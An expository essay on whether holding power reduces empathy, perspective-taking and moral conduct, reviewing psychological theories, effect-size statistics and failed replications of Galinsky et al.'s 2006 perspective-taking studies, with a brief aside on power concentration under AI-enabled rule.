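# Effects of holding power on empathy, perspective-taking and moral behavior

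## What is claimed when people say power corrupts

The saying that power corrupts owes its usual form to the English historian Lord Acton. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", he wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, in the letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Creighton edited the *English Historical Review*, and Acton had sent him a hostile review of Creighton's own history of the papacy. In his covering letter, Acton called the review "the work of an enemy", according to the appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. They disagreed about how to judge popes and kings of the past. Creighton wanted to presume in their favour, but Acton wanted to presume against them, and more strongly the more power they had held, because he thought the verdict of history had to make up for the trials they never faced.

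Acton's sentence began as a rule for historians, and he supported it with a list of crimes by the great, not with a comparison of people before and after they took office. Since the 1970s social psychologists have treated it as a hypothesis that people who hold power, or whom an experimenter has made to feel powerful, pay less attention to others, feel less for them and break rules more readily. Acton himself thought that powerful people were often bad before they took office and that office made them worse. His next sentence begins "Great men are almost always bad men", and he included those who have influence but no office.

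### Four claims in one saying

Marta Lind, an invented official, has spent ten years as an inspector in a city's building permits office, and everyone considers her fair and patient. The city makes her head of the department, where she alone decides who may build. Three years later she keeps applicants waiting for months, approves her friends' plans without proper checks, and has accepted a holiday from a developer. Her old colleagues say that power corrupted her, and they could mean any of four things.

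They could mean that she was like this all along, and that people like this go after such posts and get them. This is selection, and the worry is very old. Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone who sought power as an end in itself, as Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research for management scholars, recount. (Plato also thought such people the easiest to corrupt, so he too was mixing claims.)

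Or they could mean that the post changed her. This is change through power, which is probably what most people mean when they repeat Acton. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, describes how this might happen: subordinates praise and grovel, few dare to contradict, and jokes that once seemed harmless begin to sound like insults. On this account, Lind really did care about applicants when she took the job, but three years later she cares less.

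A third possibility is that the post revealed what she was already like. She had always wanted to favour her friends, but her old boss checked every file. Sturm and Antonakis discuss this idea at length. They argue that power frees people to express themselves, so what it brings out may depend on who they are. In that case, the same promotion would make a generous inspector more generous.

Finally, the trouble may lie in the job itself. Developers offer holidays to whoever holds it, the mayor's office phones about particular files, and there are too many files to read. Almost anyone would give way. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text in the online library Eliohs, saw that Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt might therefore excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one.

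| If the claim is right | Before promotion, next to colleagues whom the city passed over | In the post | After she leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lind already behaves worse when nobody is looking | She goes on much as before | No change |
| Change through power | No difference | Her concern for others declines, perhaps more each year, and outside work too | Her concern stays low, at least for a while |
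| Revelation | Her conduct is the same, but her private wishes differ | Her conduct moves towards her wishes; kinder people in such posts become kinder | Her conduct improves once someone checks her again; her wishes stay as they were |
| Pressure | No difference | She gives way, and so do most people who hold the post | She recovers once the offers and telephone calls stop |

Several of these can be true at once. Ambitious people with bad intentions may hide them until it is safe to show them, which would be selection followed by revelation. But testing each claim requires different data. The city could rule out selection only by drawing the new head by lot from the qualified inspectors. Laboratory experiments similarly assign power at random, though the power tends to be slight and to last less than an hour. Studies of real officeholders involve more substantial power, but it is not randomly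 assigned. Sturm and Antonakis complain that much of this fieldwork cannot exclude the possibility that corrupt people seek power in the first place. They also complain that many of the experiments let participants guess what the researcher hopes to see.

Drawing lots would not separate the other three claims. To do that, researchers would have to record what the inspectors do in private before the draw, then see whether the winners later change in the same direction or each move towards their own earlier wishes. They would also have to stop the developers' offers without changing Lind's authority, and test her again after she stepped down. This would take years and require a great deal of cooperation from the city.

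People who invoke the saying often switch between different claims without noticing. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rightly lists malevolent people getting into power and "power corrupts" as separate worries. But its argument for the second worry is that secure rulers would be tempted to abandon other people's interests whenever these became inconvenient, and would suffer nothing for it. This is an argument about incentives, and a ruler could yield to that temptation without having changed at all.

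That analysis concerns AI-enabled rule, in which AI systems carry out the orders of one person or a small group, so the rulers no longer depend on other people's cooperation. Strikes and uprisings would be much less effective, and the ruler's ordinary human care would have to provide much of the protection that elections, taxes and the fear of revolt provide now. Some hope that it would. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), expects the sort of person who would seize such power to be worse than average, but thinks that person might behave better once secure, having less to gain from mistreating anyone. That helps only if whatever care the ruler had at the start lasts for years, and change through power is the claim that it would not.

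### Power, status and wealth

Power is control over things that other people want or fear losing, and cannot easily get or keep without you. Lind has it because nobody in the city can build without her signature. If the city opened a second permits office, she would have less power, though she herself would be no different. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) defines power similarly, as influence over another person's outcomes through resources and punishments. Sturm and Antonakis find such definitions too narrow, because a police officer who walks into a bar in uniform changes how people behave without giving or withholding anything. They prefer to define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. The two definitions differ less than they seem to, since everybody in the bar knows that the officer can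 arrest them.

Two distinctions within power matter more. Social power is power over other people, whereas personal power is freedom from their influence. A hermit who grows his own food has personal power but no social power. A person's sense of power, which researchers measure by questionnaire, can also differ from their actual control. Lind may run the department and still feel that she has to do whatever the mayor wants.

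Status is respect and admiration from others. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Social Hierarchy*, treat power and status as distinct bases of rank, and people can have one without the other. Prison guards, in Tobore's example, have great power over prisoners but little public esteem. A celebrated surgeon who has retired may still be esteemed but have power over nobody. The distinction matters because power and status may have different effects. Sturm and Antonakis cite a 2012 paper by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more fairly and power with treating them less fairly. If a study raised both at once, the two effects could cancel out and the study would miss them.

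Wealth is different again, because it gives power only where other people need the money. A lottery winner who lives alone and employs no one gains very little power over anyone. Tobore's review of the corrupting effects of power does not separate these concepts. Its evidence includes drivers of expensive cars who fail to stop for pedestrians, and people who divorced more often after weight-loss surgery improved their looks. Such findings may be evidence about the effects of money or good looks, but they are weak evidence about what controlling others does to a person.

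### Reading people, caring about them, treating them well

"Empathy" causes even more confusion than "power". Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* divides it into sharing another person's feelings, understanding those feelings, and compassion, which adds the motivation to do something about them. Zaki and Ochsner (2016) make nearly the same distinctions. *What is Sympathy?* adds personal distress, meaning one's own upset at seeing someone suffer, which could as easily lead a person to leave as to help.

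Three terms recur throughout the research on power. Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. It can go wrong when someone imagines herself in the other person's place instead of imagining that person's experience. Lind, for example, might picture how she would feel about a six-month delay while on her own salary, and badly misjudge a small builder's situation. Empathic accuracy is how correctly a person judges what someone else feels. Empathic concern is feeling for someone in need and wanting them to be better off.

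A torturer needs empathic accuracy. So does a con artist, who has to notice the moment when a victim begins to doubt. Neither has any concern for the person they are reading so well, and Lind, if she takes bribes, will do better at it when she can tell which applicants are desperate. It goes the other way too, as with parents who love a teenager dearly and misjudge his mood every evening. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, a paper on *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*

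 between reading other people's minds and treating them well, puts the relation carefully: accuracy about someone in distress makes it easier to help them, and by no means guarantees it.

Moral behavior is what a person does when other people's interests or shared rules are at stake, such as cheating, lying, sharing fairly or helping. People can behave morally without caring about others. An official who privately despises applicants may treat them all correctly because an auditor reads the files. This is an effect of accountability, which means having to answer to others who can reward or punish what one does. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether powerful people misread faces, care less about others, or cheat.

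### The power paradox

The best-known modern version of Acton's remark comes from Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley. In *Why Leaders Must Give Away Power in Order to Keep Influence*, Keltner (2016) describes what he calls the power paradox. He argues that people gain power through practices that advance the interests of others, such as empathy, fairness and generosity, but that these practices vanish once they have it, and they begin to act in impulsive, self-serving ways that lead to their fall. Put less dramatically, the claim is that having influence weakens the attention to others that helped people gain it.

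The stated cause varies between sources. In the 2016 article, it is "power, success, or wealth", and the evidence includes people who rise in social class. Keltner told PBS that feeling powerful turns people into "impulsive sociopaths". Actual control, the feeling of control and money are different causes, so a study of one doesn't establish the effects of the other two.

The paradox also differs from Acton's view on who gains power. If groups give influence to people who look after others, those who rise should start out better than average. Keltner and colleagues support this by arguing that bullying is a poor route to the top because subordinates can form alliances. In one of their studies, 48 members of a student fraternity teased one another in groups of four, and peers saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful. They also cite work that tested whether outgoing students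 would gain standing as groups formed in a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed residence hall. Highly extraverted students did so in the fraternity and the sorority.

This is fairly weak support for the idea that kindness leads to power. Extraversion covers assertiveness and energy as well as warmth, and the students rated one another's influence, prominence and respect, which mixes power with status. A more important limitation is that the members of these groups decided who had influence, whereas someone who inherits a throne or takes one with soldiers doesn't need the group's approval. Keltner could be wrong about how people gain power and still be right that having it weakens their attention to others. Psychologists have offered several competing theories of why it might.

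### How to read the numbers

Most of the experimental evidence consists of differences between group averages. Suppose researchers make 50 people feel powerful and 50 feel powerless, then ask them all to name the emotions in 40 photographs of faces. The powerless get 28 right on average and the powerful 26. Whether that difference is large depends on how much scores vary within each group, which the standard deviation measures. Suppose it is 4. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 2/4, or 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.5, a powerless person picked at random would outscore a powerful one about 64 times in 100, so many powerful people would still outscore many powerless ones.

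Repeating the study with another hundred people would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For the invented study, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is from almost no effect to a large one.

Another team then carries out a direct replication, which repeats the study with the same method and, as is usual, more people, in this case 500 in each group. The powerless again average 28 and the powerful 27.6, so d is 0.1, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.2. The replication shows that the effect, if there is one, is probably too small to notice in daily life. It does not prove the original result false, because the two intervals overlap slightly.

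Small studies can also make an effect look larger than it is if journals print mainly the studies that detect something. A study's sensitivity is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, where detecting usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. If the true d were 0.2, a study with 50 people per group would detect it about one time in six, and a study with 500 per group almost nine times in ten. With 50 per group, the observed d must be about 0.4 or more to count as a detection, so the studies that detect the effect would report it at twice its real size or more.

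## Theories of how power affects attention to others

Psychologists disagree about whether power increases or decreases attention to others. Some hold that power loosens restraint, removes the need to study other people, or makes other people seem distant. Others think that it strengthens whatever a person was already inclined to do, or that it can make people feel responsible for those who depend on them. These theories often lead to similar predictions about a manager in an ordinary firm, but they differ much more about a ruler on whom everyone depends and whose power nobody can take away.

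Most of this theorizing is about attention, so it bears more directly on empathic accuracy than on empathic concern.

### Plenty of reward and little threat

The most influential account is the approach-inhibition theory that Keltner published in 2003 with Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. The theory holds that powerful people have money, praise and opportunities within reach, and few people can hurt them. These circumstances activate the approach system, a set of brain processes that moves animals towards things they want. An active approach system makes people notice rewards, feel good, think automatically and act with less restraint, according to *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017). People without power face more threats and punishments, which activate an inhibition system that interrupts what they are doing and makes them watchful and uneasy.

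Marta Lind, the hypothetical permits official, used to watch her boss's face for signs of annoyance because he could make trouble for her. Now that she runs the department, she has little to fear from an annoyed applicant, and she sees opportunities everywhere. If the theory is right, she will start interrupting people and think of applicants mainly in terms of what they can do for her, even if she doesn't dislike any of them.

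Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson expected these effects to depend on how stable the power is and whether its holder is accountable to anyone. A dictator who employs a food taster has power over a whole country, but the threat to his life should keep his inhibition system active. The theory's predictions are close to their worst for a ruler who faces no such threat, because rewards are unlimited and nothing restrains the ruler.

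The hardest part of the theory to establish is the middle step, which involves reward and threat. An experiment may find that people who are made to feel powerful become ruder, without showing that reward or threat played any role. Magee and Smith (2013), who were proposing a rival theory in *The social distance theory of power*, see limits both in what this theory can predict and in the direct evidence for its mechanism. It would count against the theory if powerful people neglected others without being more drawn to rewards, or if people who faced no threat were no less restrained than anyone else. In 2025 researchers tested the theory in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

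Guinote keeps the approach system but drops the emphasis on pleasure. In her view, powerful people have strong agendas and pursue them harder, and the goals that come with their post or character usually take priority over food, sex and other pleasures. They might neglect people simply because those people are irrelevant to their goals.

### Who is worth studying

Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, explains the inattention without any appeal to reward. People study those who control what happens to them, because they want to predict what those people will do and, if possible, influence it. An employee therefore learns the boss's moods in some detail. The boss does not need to learn the employee's moods, and a boss with forty employees could not keep track of them all anyway. Bosses with a strong need to dominate may not want to. Having paid less attention, they are more likely to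 fall back on stereotypes. (The need to dominate would be a case of selection, as the boss had it before the promotion. The lack of need and the overload come with the post.)

In one test of this theory, Goodwin, Fiske and colleagues gave some participants a 30% say in which high-school students would get internships and gave others no say. They timed how long everyone spent on the parts of the applications that fitted or contradicted a stereotype. Participants with a say spent relatively more time on the information that fitted the stereotype.

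Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, doubted the evidence from reading times, because reading something for longer does not mean remembering it or believing it, and because the participants had no dealings with the applicants. In their first study, they had students at the University of Colorado play either a professor or a student in an e-mail exchange, and analysed the results of 82 of them. Each participant received twelve computer-scripted messages that appeared to come from four people. The "students" asked for things such as a meeting about a late assignment, and the "professors" decided whether to agree. Every message contained a relevant detail and an irrelevant one, for example that the sender had once played on the amateur golf circuit. The researchers then tested how well participants remembered each sender and distinguished between them.

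The professors did better than the students in the first two studies. In a third, Overbeck and Park added a task that directed the professors' responsibility towards the organisation instead of the people in it, which weakened their advantage.

These results contradict the simple version of Fiske's theory, in which control over others is enough to reduce attention to them. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that people pay attention to what they need to know. Professors need to know what a request says if they have to decide on it, and they need to know less about the person who sent it if they are focused on the organisation.

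Overbeck and Park argue that powerful people always need some knowledge of those around them, because they keep their position only while they do what others expect of someone in it. They apply this even to despots, who depend on guards for protection and have to behave as the guards expect a despot to. Fiske's reasoning would then suggest that a despot studies the guards closely and hardly looks at the farmers. If the guards were machines that always obeyed, the despot would have no selfish reason to study anybody.

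### Distance

Magee and Smith also begin with dependence, but in their theory it affects attention by changing how distant people feel from each other. Lind needs each applicant less than the applicant needs her, so she feels more distant than the applicant does. People who feel distant from someone compare themselves with that person less, are less influenced by them, and spend less time wondering what they are thinking.

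Distance also makes thinking more abstract. Lind, for example, begins to think about "the backlog" instead of a man with a leaking roof. The theory links abstract thinking to greater certainty and a closer match between people's values and their behavior, among other things. That last link complicates the prediction, because a very distant ruler might act consistently on high principles and fail to notice who was being hurt as a result.

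If dependence is what counts, a ruler who needs nobody should feel about as distant from other people as anyone can. But *Why Not All the Powerful Abuse?*, a later paper that builds on the theory, traces distance to two things: a person's own wish to connect with others and the expectation that others will wish to connect in return. These could differ for an absolute ruler, who may have little need for company even though everybody at court is plainly desperate to be near the throne.

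Researchers used social distance to explain the effects of power before they had much direct evidence that power increases it, as Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) point out in *Power Increases Social Distance*. They ran five experiments and concluded that it does. At least one result is awkward for this theory because it suggests that powerful people can feel closer to others. Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* describes a conference study, begun by Emily Rutter as an undergraduate project, in which people who felt powerful were less afraid of being judged because they felt more similar to the person judging them. A single conference study is thin evidence, but it suggests that powerful people may also lose touch by assuming that everyone else wants what they want.

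### Power as an amplifier

None of this explains why some people seem to behave better with power. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh offered an explanation in 2001 by comparing people who approach relationships differently. People with a communal orientation help because the other person needs it, whereas those with an exchange orientation expect something comparable in return. In one experiment, participants sat either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair in front of it, then divided a set of exercises between themselves and another participant who had not arrived yet. Another experiment used word puzzles with answers such as "boss" instead of the chairs.

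*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) summarizes research in which power made communal people more generous and exchange-oriented people more self-serving, while the two types did not differ when they lacked power. If power simply reduced concern for others, it should have made the communal people less generous too.

At least three theories could explain why power affects people differently. Chen and her co-authors thought that people learn to associate power with particular goals. Someone who has spent years looking after others while in charge would do so automatically when put in charge again. Howard, Gardner and Thompson (2007) argued more simply that power gives people the means to act, and different people use it differently. DeMarree, Briñol and Petty (2014), in *The effects of power on prosocial outcomes*, proposed that power makes people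 more confident in whatever they are thinking. The thought "I should help" becomes "I'm sure I should help", and people also become more confident in their nasty thoughts.

To tell these explanations apart, DeMarree and colleagues randomly assigned which thoughts people were prompted to have, and gave nobody any real power. In their first experiment, 94 students at Ohio State University filled in the missing letters of words related either to competition, such as "victory", or to cooperation, such as "share". The students then did a common laboratory recall task, writing about times when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then rated how competitive and how cooperative they were, each from 0 to 99. Among students who wrote about having power, the cooperation words led to more cooperative self-ratings than the competition words did. The effect size d was about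 0.6, assuming the groups were equal in size, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero. Among students who wrote about lacking power, the words made no clear difference.

The second experiment reversed the methods. Seventy-six students in Madrid recalled two occasions when they had helped someone, or two when they had been aggressive, and then completed words that suggested power or the lack of it. They then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were in the next two months to lend classmates their notes and to introduce themselves to another student. In the powerful group, those who had recalled helping gave much higher ratings than those who had recalled aggression (d ≈ 1.3). In the powerless group, the ratings barely differed.

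A d of 1.3 from about 38 people is suspiciously large, and the outcome was only what students said they would do about lecture notes. Neither experiment had a control group without a power manipulation, so feeling powerful may have strengthened the thoughts, or feeling powerless may have weakened them. DeMarree and colleagues admit this. They also admit that power might make people more impulsive, so that they act on their first thought without being any more confident in it.

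Galinsky and colleagues tested an idea related to amplification, that power makes people less influenced by their surroundings. In one of five experiments, 52 students invented names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers after seeing examples with the usual endings. Students who had first completed words about power invented an average of 2.7 names without those endings, compared with 1.5 for the rest. In a more relevant experiment, participants were about to negotiate with someone whose reputation they knew. Their own general attitude to sharing mattered more, relative to the opponent's reputation, if they had power. A promotion might make Lind less influenced by the developers' offers, but also by her colleagues' disapproval if she accepted them.

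Guinote's earlier theory that powerful people respond flexibly to each situation seems to conflict with this. Galinsky and colleagues reconcile the two by suggesting that powerful people notice whatever serves their current goals and ignore the rest.

These versions of the theory have different implications for how an absolute ruler would behave. If Chen and her co-authors are right, a ruler's lifelong habits determine how they use power, so a kind ruler should stay kind. Sturm and Antonakis would add moral identity, or how central being a good person is to someone's view of themselves. If DeMarree and colleagues are right, passing thoughts also matter, so much depends on who advises the ruler.

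Unless researchers measure people's dispositions beforehand, they can also use amplification to explain nearly any result after the fact, because some goal or trait was always active. It would count against the theory if people who started out kind became less kind with power while equally kind people without power did not.

### Power as a duty

People with power over others can see it as an opportunity to do what they like or as a responsibility to look after those who depend on them. Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A matter of focus*, argue that people usually notice the opportunity and often overlook the responsibility. Those who see the responsibility think about how their decisions affect others, and so pay more attention to them. Earlier studies had found such an effect mostly in people who already cared about others, or about the particular person. Scholl and colleagues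 wanted to know whether just thinking about someone else beforehand would be enough to produce it.

In the first experiment, 76 students wrote about a happy event in their own life or in someone else's. They all then imagined organizing a big sports event and made decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. Those who had written about another person felt more responsible for others (7.0 versus 6.4 on a nine-point scale, d ≈ 0.5). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much opportunity they saw in the role.

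A second experiment, with 85 students, also included people in a weak position. Students who imagined being managers felt more responsible than those who imagined being assistants if they had first written about someone else (6.6 against 5.1). Among students who had written about themselves, the difference was smaller (6.0 against 5.5) and could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, focusing on another person raised the sense of responsibility, but imagining oneself in that person's place did not. Scholl and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who imagine themselves in another's place tend to start from their own point of view.

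These effects are modest, and they concern what people say about imaginary jobs. The theory would have a serious problem if people who felt responsible treated subordinates no better than others do. The experiments also concern people who are just about to receive power, and their initial sense of duty may not last through years in the post.

Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, thinks that standard laboratory methods may have hidden the link between power and responsibility. Tost distinguishes the conscious sense of being powerful from the unconscious associations that the idea of power triggers, many of which involve assertive behavior. For instance, the word puzzle that DeMarree and colleagues used included "dominate" and "supremacy", and nobody's welfare depended on the students who solved it. Tost predicts that people who hold real power and feel powerful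 will tend to feel responsible and respond more to other people's views and needs. Feeling powerful can also make them more assertive, so the two tendencies may compete.

When one person has total power, everybody's welfare depends on them, so their duty is as great as it could be, but it is less clear whether they would feel it. Bosses who neglect their duties risk losing the confidence of their staff or board, and some of their apparent sense of responsibility may be a response to that risk. A ruler whose position is secure doesn't face that risk, so only conscience would motivate them to fulfill their duty.

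### Power over people and freedom from people

Much of the disagreement arises because "power" usually refers to two different things. In *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) distinguish social from personal power and argue that the two have opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on the approach system. Stapel later admitted to inventing data for other papers, so the distinction is safer to use than the results.

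Social power means that others depend on you, and this dependence creates the sense of duty. Personal power means that you don't depend on others, and in the theories of Fiske and of Magee and Smith, this independence reduces attention to other people. Most managers have a fair amount of social power but limited personal power, because they answer to someone above them and need their staff to cooperate. Overbeck and Park criticize most theories for treating the powerful person as an absolute figure who answers to nobody, a description that fits hardly any modern boss but does fit a secure absolute ruler, who has both kinds of power in full.

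| Theory | Predicted change under total, secure power | Why | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-inhibition | Erosion | Rewards everywhere and no threat to restrain the ruler | Neglect of others without any stronger pull towards rewards |
| Fiske's account | Erosion of attention; goodwill might survive | The ruler needs nobody and has too many subjects to study | Close attention to people who are of no use to the ruler |
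| Social distance | Erosion, perhaps along with firm principles | No dependence, so the greatest distance and the most abstract thinking | Powerful people who feel closer to others |
| Amplification | Kind rulers become kinder and cruel ones crueller | Nothing outside the ruler competes with the ruler's own goals and thoughts | Kind and unkind people who all change in the same direction |
| Responsibility | Greater care, if the ruler sees power as a duty | Everyone depends on the ruler | A sense of duty that does not affect conduct, or fades in office |

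## Perspective-taking experiments and their replications

Most of these theories predict that people with power will put less work into finding out what others see, know and feel. The best-known test is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, in which Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) ran four experiments and a questionnaire study on 252 people in total. They concluded that power goes with a weaker tendency to understand how other people see, think and feel. Ten years later, a large group of laboratories repeated one of the experiments on nearly 3,000 people and found almost no effect. The other four studies have had much less scrutiny, so the evidence for the finding is weaker than its fame suggests, although nobody has refuted all of it.

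### The recall task

To make people feel powerful or powerless, the researchers used the recall task, in which people write about a time when they had power or lacked it. Galinsky and two colleagues introduced the task in 2003, in an experiment where people who had written about having power were more likely to move a fan blowing cold air in their faces. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual instructions, which define having power over someone as evaluating them or controlling whether they get something they want. Participants describe what happened and how it felt, then start a seemingly unrelated task.

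Like other experiments that assign power at random, the task rules out selection. It is also quick and costs almost nothing, which must be partly why so many researchers use it.

Its most obvious weakness is that it does not give anyone power. At best, it changes people's sense of power for a few minutes, while they still depend on others as much as before. It is therefore a poor test of theories such as Fiske's and Magee and Smith's, in which powerful people neglect others because they do not actually need them.

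The memories also differ in more than power. Someone who writes about a manager shouting at them in front of customers is probably also recalling humiliation, and a bad mood could affect the next task on its own. Researchers check that the recall task has worked, but the usual check is weak. In one of the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, people who recalled having power rated their power in the remembered incident at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for people who recalled lacking it. This shows that they followed the instructions, but remembering the incident may not have made them feel powerful or powerless again.

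The task is also open to Sturm and Antonakis's complaint that participants may guess its purpose.

### The 2006 studies

In the first experiment, 57 people did the recall task and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A self-oriented E reads correctly to the person drawing it but looks backwards to anyone facing them. Eight of the 24 people in the high-power group (33%) drew a self-oriented E, compared with 4 of the 33 in the low-power group (12%). Nobody had told them to think about an onlooker, so the task measures whether people take another's viewpoint spontaneously rather than whether they can.

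The second experiment tested whether people consider what someone else knows, rather than what someone else sees. Forty-two undergraduates read a story in which they and a colleague have a poor meal at a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The colleague then e-mails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend was not at the dinner and has no reason to suspect it. The students rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for those who had recalled lacking it (d = 0.77). The students who had recalled having power seem to have forgotten that the friend did not know the meal was bad.

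This is a common and costly mistake. For example, the head of a permits office might write to a builder that his file "is in the usual queue". She knows the queue is eight months long, but he doesn't, so he hires his crew for March.

A version with the story reversed, tested on 51 people, also supported the theory. Reversing the story was a sensible check because feeling powerful might make people more likely to hear sarcasm, which alone could have produced the first result.

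In the third experiment, a test of empathic accuracy, 70 people tried to identify the emotions on other people's faces, and those who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a neutral control group. Finally, 32 people filled in questionnaires, and those with a greater sense of power described themselves as less inclined to take other people's perspectives. The questionnaire study can't show whether the sense of power or the lower inclination came first. It also relies on people knowing how often they consider someone else's point of view, and those who rarely do so may be the least likely to notice.

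None of the five studies measured empathic concern.

### How much small samples can establish

The E experiment is a simple example of how to calculate an odds ratio, because its result consists of four counts. In the high-power group, 8 people drew a self-oriented E and 16 did not, so the odds were 8/16, or 0.5. In the low-power group, 4 did and 29 did not, so the odds were 4/29, or about 0.14. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 3.6. If power made no difference, the true ratio would be 1.

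To find the 95% interval, statisticians take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which here is 1.29. Its standard error is the square root of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/29, or 0.69. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.06 to 2.63, which converts back to ratios of roughly 0.9 to 14. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with odds fourteen times as high among the powerful.

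More than half of the variance of the log odds ratio comes from the term 1/4, which stands for the four low-power participants who drew a self-oriented E. If two of the eight high-power participants who did so had drawn theirs the other way round, the odds ratio would have been 2.4, with an interval of about 0.6 to 10. A result that depends this much on two participants is weak support for a theory of power.

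The restaurant experiment gave slightly stronger evidence. Its interval for d runs from 0.12 to 1.41, which counts against the idea that feeling powerful makes people better at this task but leaves the size of the harm very uncertain. With 21 people in each group, the observed d had to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could only have reported a large effect or none.

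The paper's results were consistent across several quite different measures, which is more persuasive than one experiment repeated with small changes. But small studies should fail fairly often even when the effect is real. If the true d were 0.5 in each case, three experiments with 42, 51 and 70 people would all detect it only about 8% of the time. Either the effect was very large, the researchers were lucky, or some attempts went unreported, which meta-analysts have formal tests for. A much larger sample can at least settle whether the effect is very large.

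### Many Labs 3

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) included a replication of the 2006 work, although its main purpose was different. It tested whether students who take part in experiments at the end of a semester give different results from those who take part at the beginning, as many psychologists suspect. The researchers tested ten known effects in 20 groups of student participants in the United States and Canada, and in one online sample. They say that they chose no study because of specific doubts about it, although they did want some recent, high-profile effects that might prove fragile. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and they thank Galinsky and Inesi, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, among others.

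The replication used only the first version of the restaurant story from the 2006 paper. In it, 2,969 people did the recall task and rated the e-mail. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80, a d of 0.03 with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. A sample that large would almost always detect a true d of 0.2. The original study's interval begins at 0.12, so the two intervals do not overlap.

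Results varied across the 21 samples no more than expected by chance, and only one sample showed a detectable effect in the predicted direction. The average therefore does not seem to combine a strong effect in some places with a reversed one in others.

One possible defense of the original study is that participants in the replication were not really trying. Baumeister, a social psychologist at the University of Queensland, argues that low engagement may explain why some findings fail to replicate in projects with many sites, and that people who run replications have different incentives from those who made the discovery. The first point deserves some weight here, because the recall task surely depends on participants making an effort to remember something. They worked through a long series of tasks in half an hour, and 37% of the students failed a rather tricky test of whether they had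 read the instructions.

Ebersole and colleagues checked several versions of this objection and found no support for any of them. The effect of power did not depend on whether people had passed the attention test, and it was no larger among those who wrote more about their memory or those who did the power experiment first, before they could get tired. Perhaps nobody in the sample was engaged enough, but then it is difficult to say how engaged the 42 students in 2006 were, and why the later participants at 20 universities were so different.

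Ebersole and colleagues say that the effect was indistinguishable from zero with these people, materials and procedures. They rightly add that this does not show that the original result or the theory is false. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one replication, Many Labs 3, for the 2006 paper and marks it as failed. A reader could easily think this applies to the whole paper, but the replication covered only one of its five studies.

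How much the failed replication in Many Labs 3 counts against the other experiments is a matter of judgement. The reversed restaurant story is so similar to the original that it is hard to see why only one of them would work. Many Labs 3 is weaker evidence about reading faces, which is a different skill from remembering what somebody else knows.

### Repeating the E

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) reported a second, much less prominent test of the drawing task in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1 Provide Mixed Evidence*. They repeated the experiment in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. Across all samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

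They do not say in their abstract which way round they calculated the ratio, and its meaning depends on this. If they put the high-power group in the numerator, as in the worked example above, powerful people drew slightly fewer self-oriented Es than powerless people did. If they put the low-power group in the numerator, or counted the Es that faced the onlooker, the ratio has to be inverted to about 1.2, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.8, which leans slightly towards the theory.

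On either reading, the interval includes 1 and excludes a ratio as large as 3.6, so there is no clear effect, although a small one could still exist. On the reading more favourable to the theory, if 12% of powerless people drew a self-oriented E, about 20% of powerful people would do so at the top of the interval, compared with 33% in the original experiment. The new interval overlaps the original one because the original is so wide.

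| 2006 study | People | Comparison | Repeated by | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E on the forehead | 57 | High power with low power | Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk | No clear effect; odds ratio 0.85 (0.55 to 1.33) |
| Restaurant message | 42 | High power with low power | Ebersole and colleagues | d = 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |
| Restaurant message, reversed | 51 | High power with low power | Neither team | – |
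| Emotions on faces | 70 | High power with a neutral group | Neither team | – |
| Questionnaires | 32 | None; a correlation | Neither team | – |

### Does the memory have to come easily?

Galinsky, Rucker and Magee (2016) replied to Many Labs 3 in the same journal with a two-page comment, *Power and Perspective-Taking*. A year later, Galinsky and Rucker, with Lammers and Dubois, made a more general defence of the recall task using new experiments.

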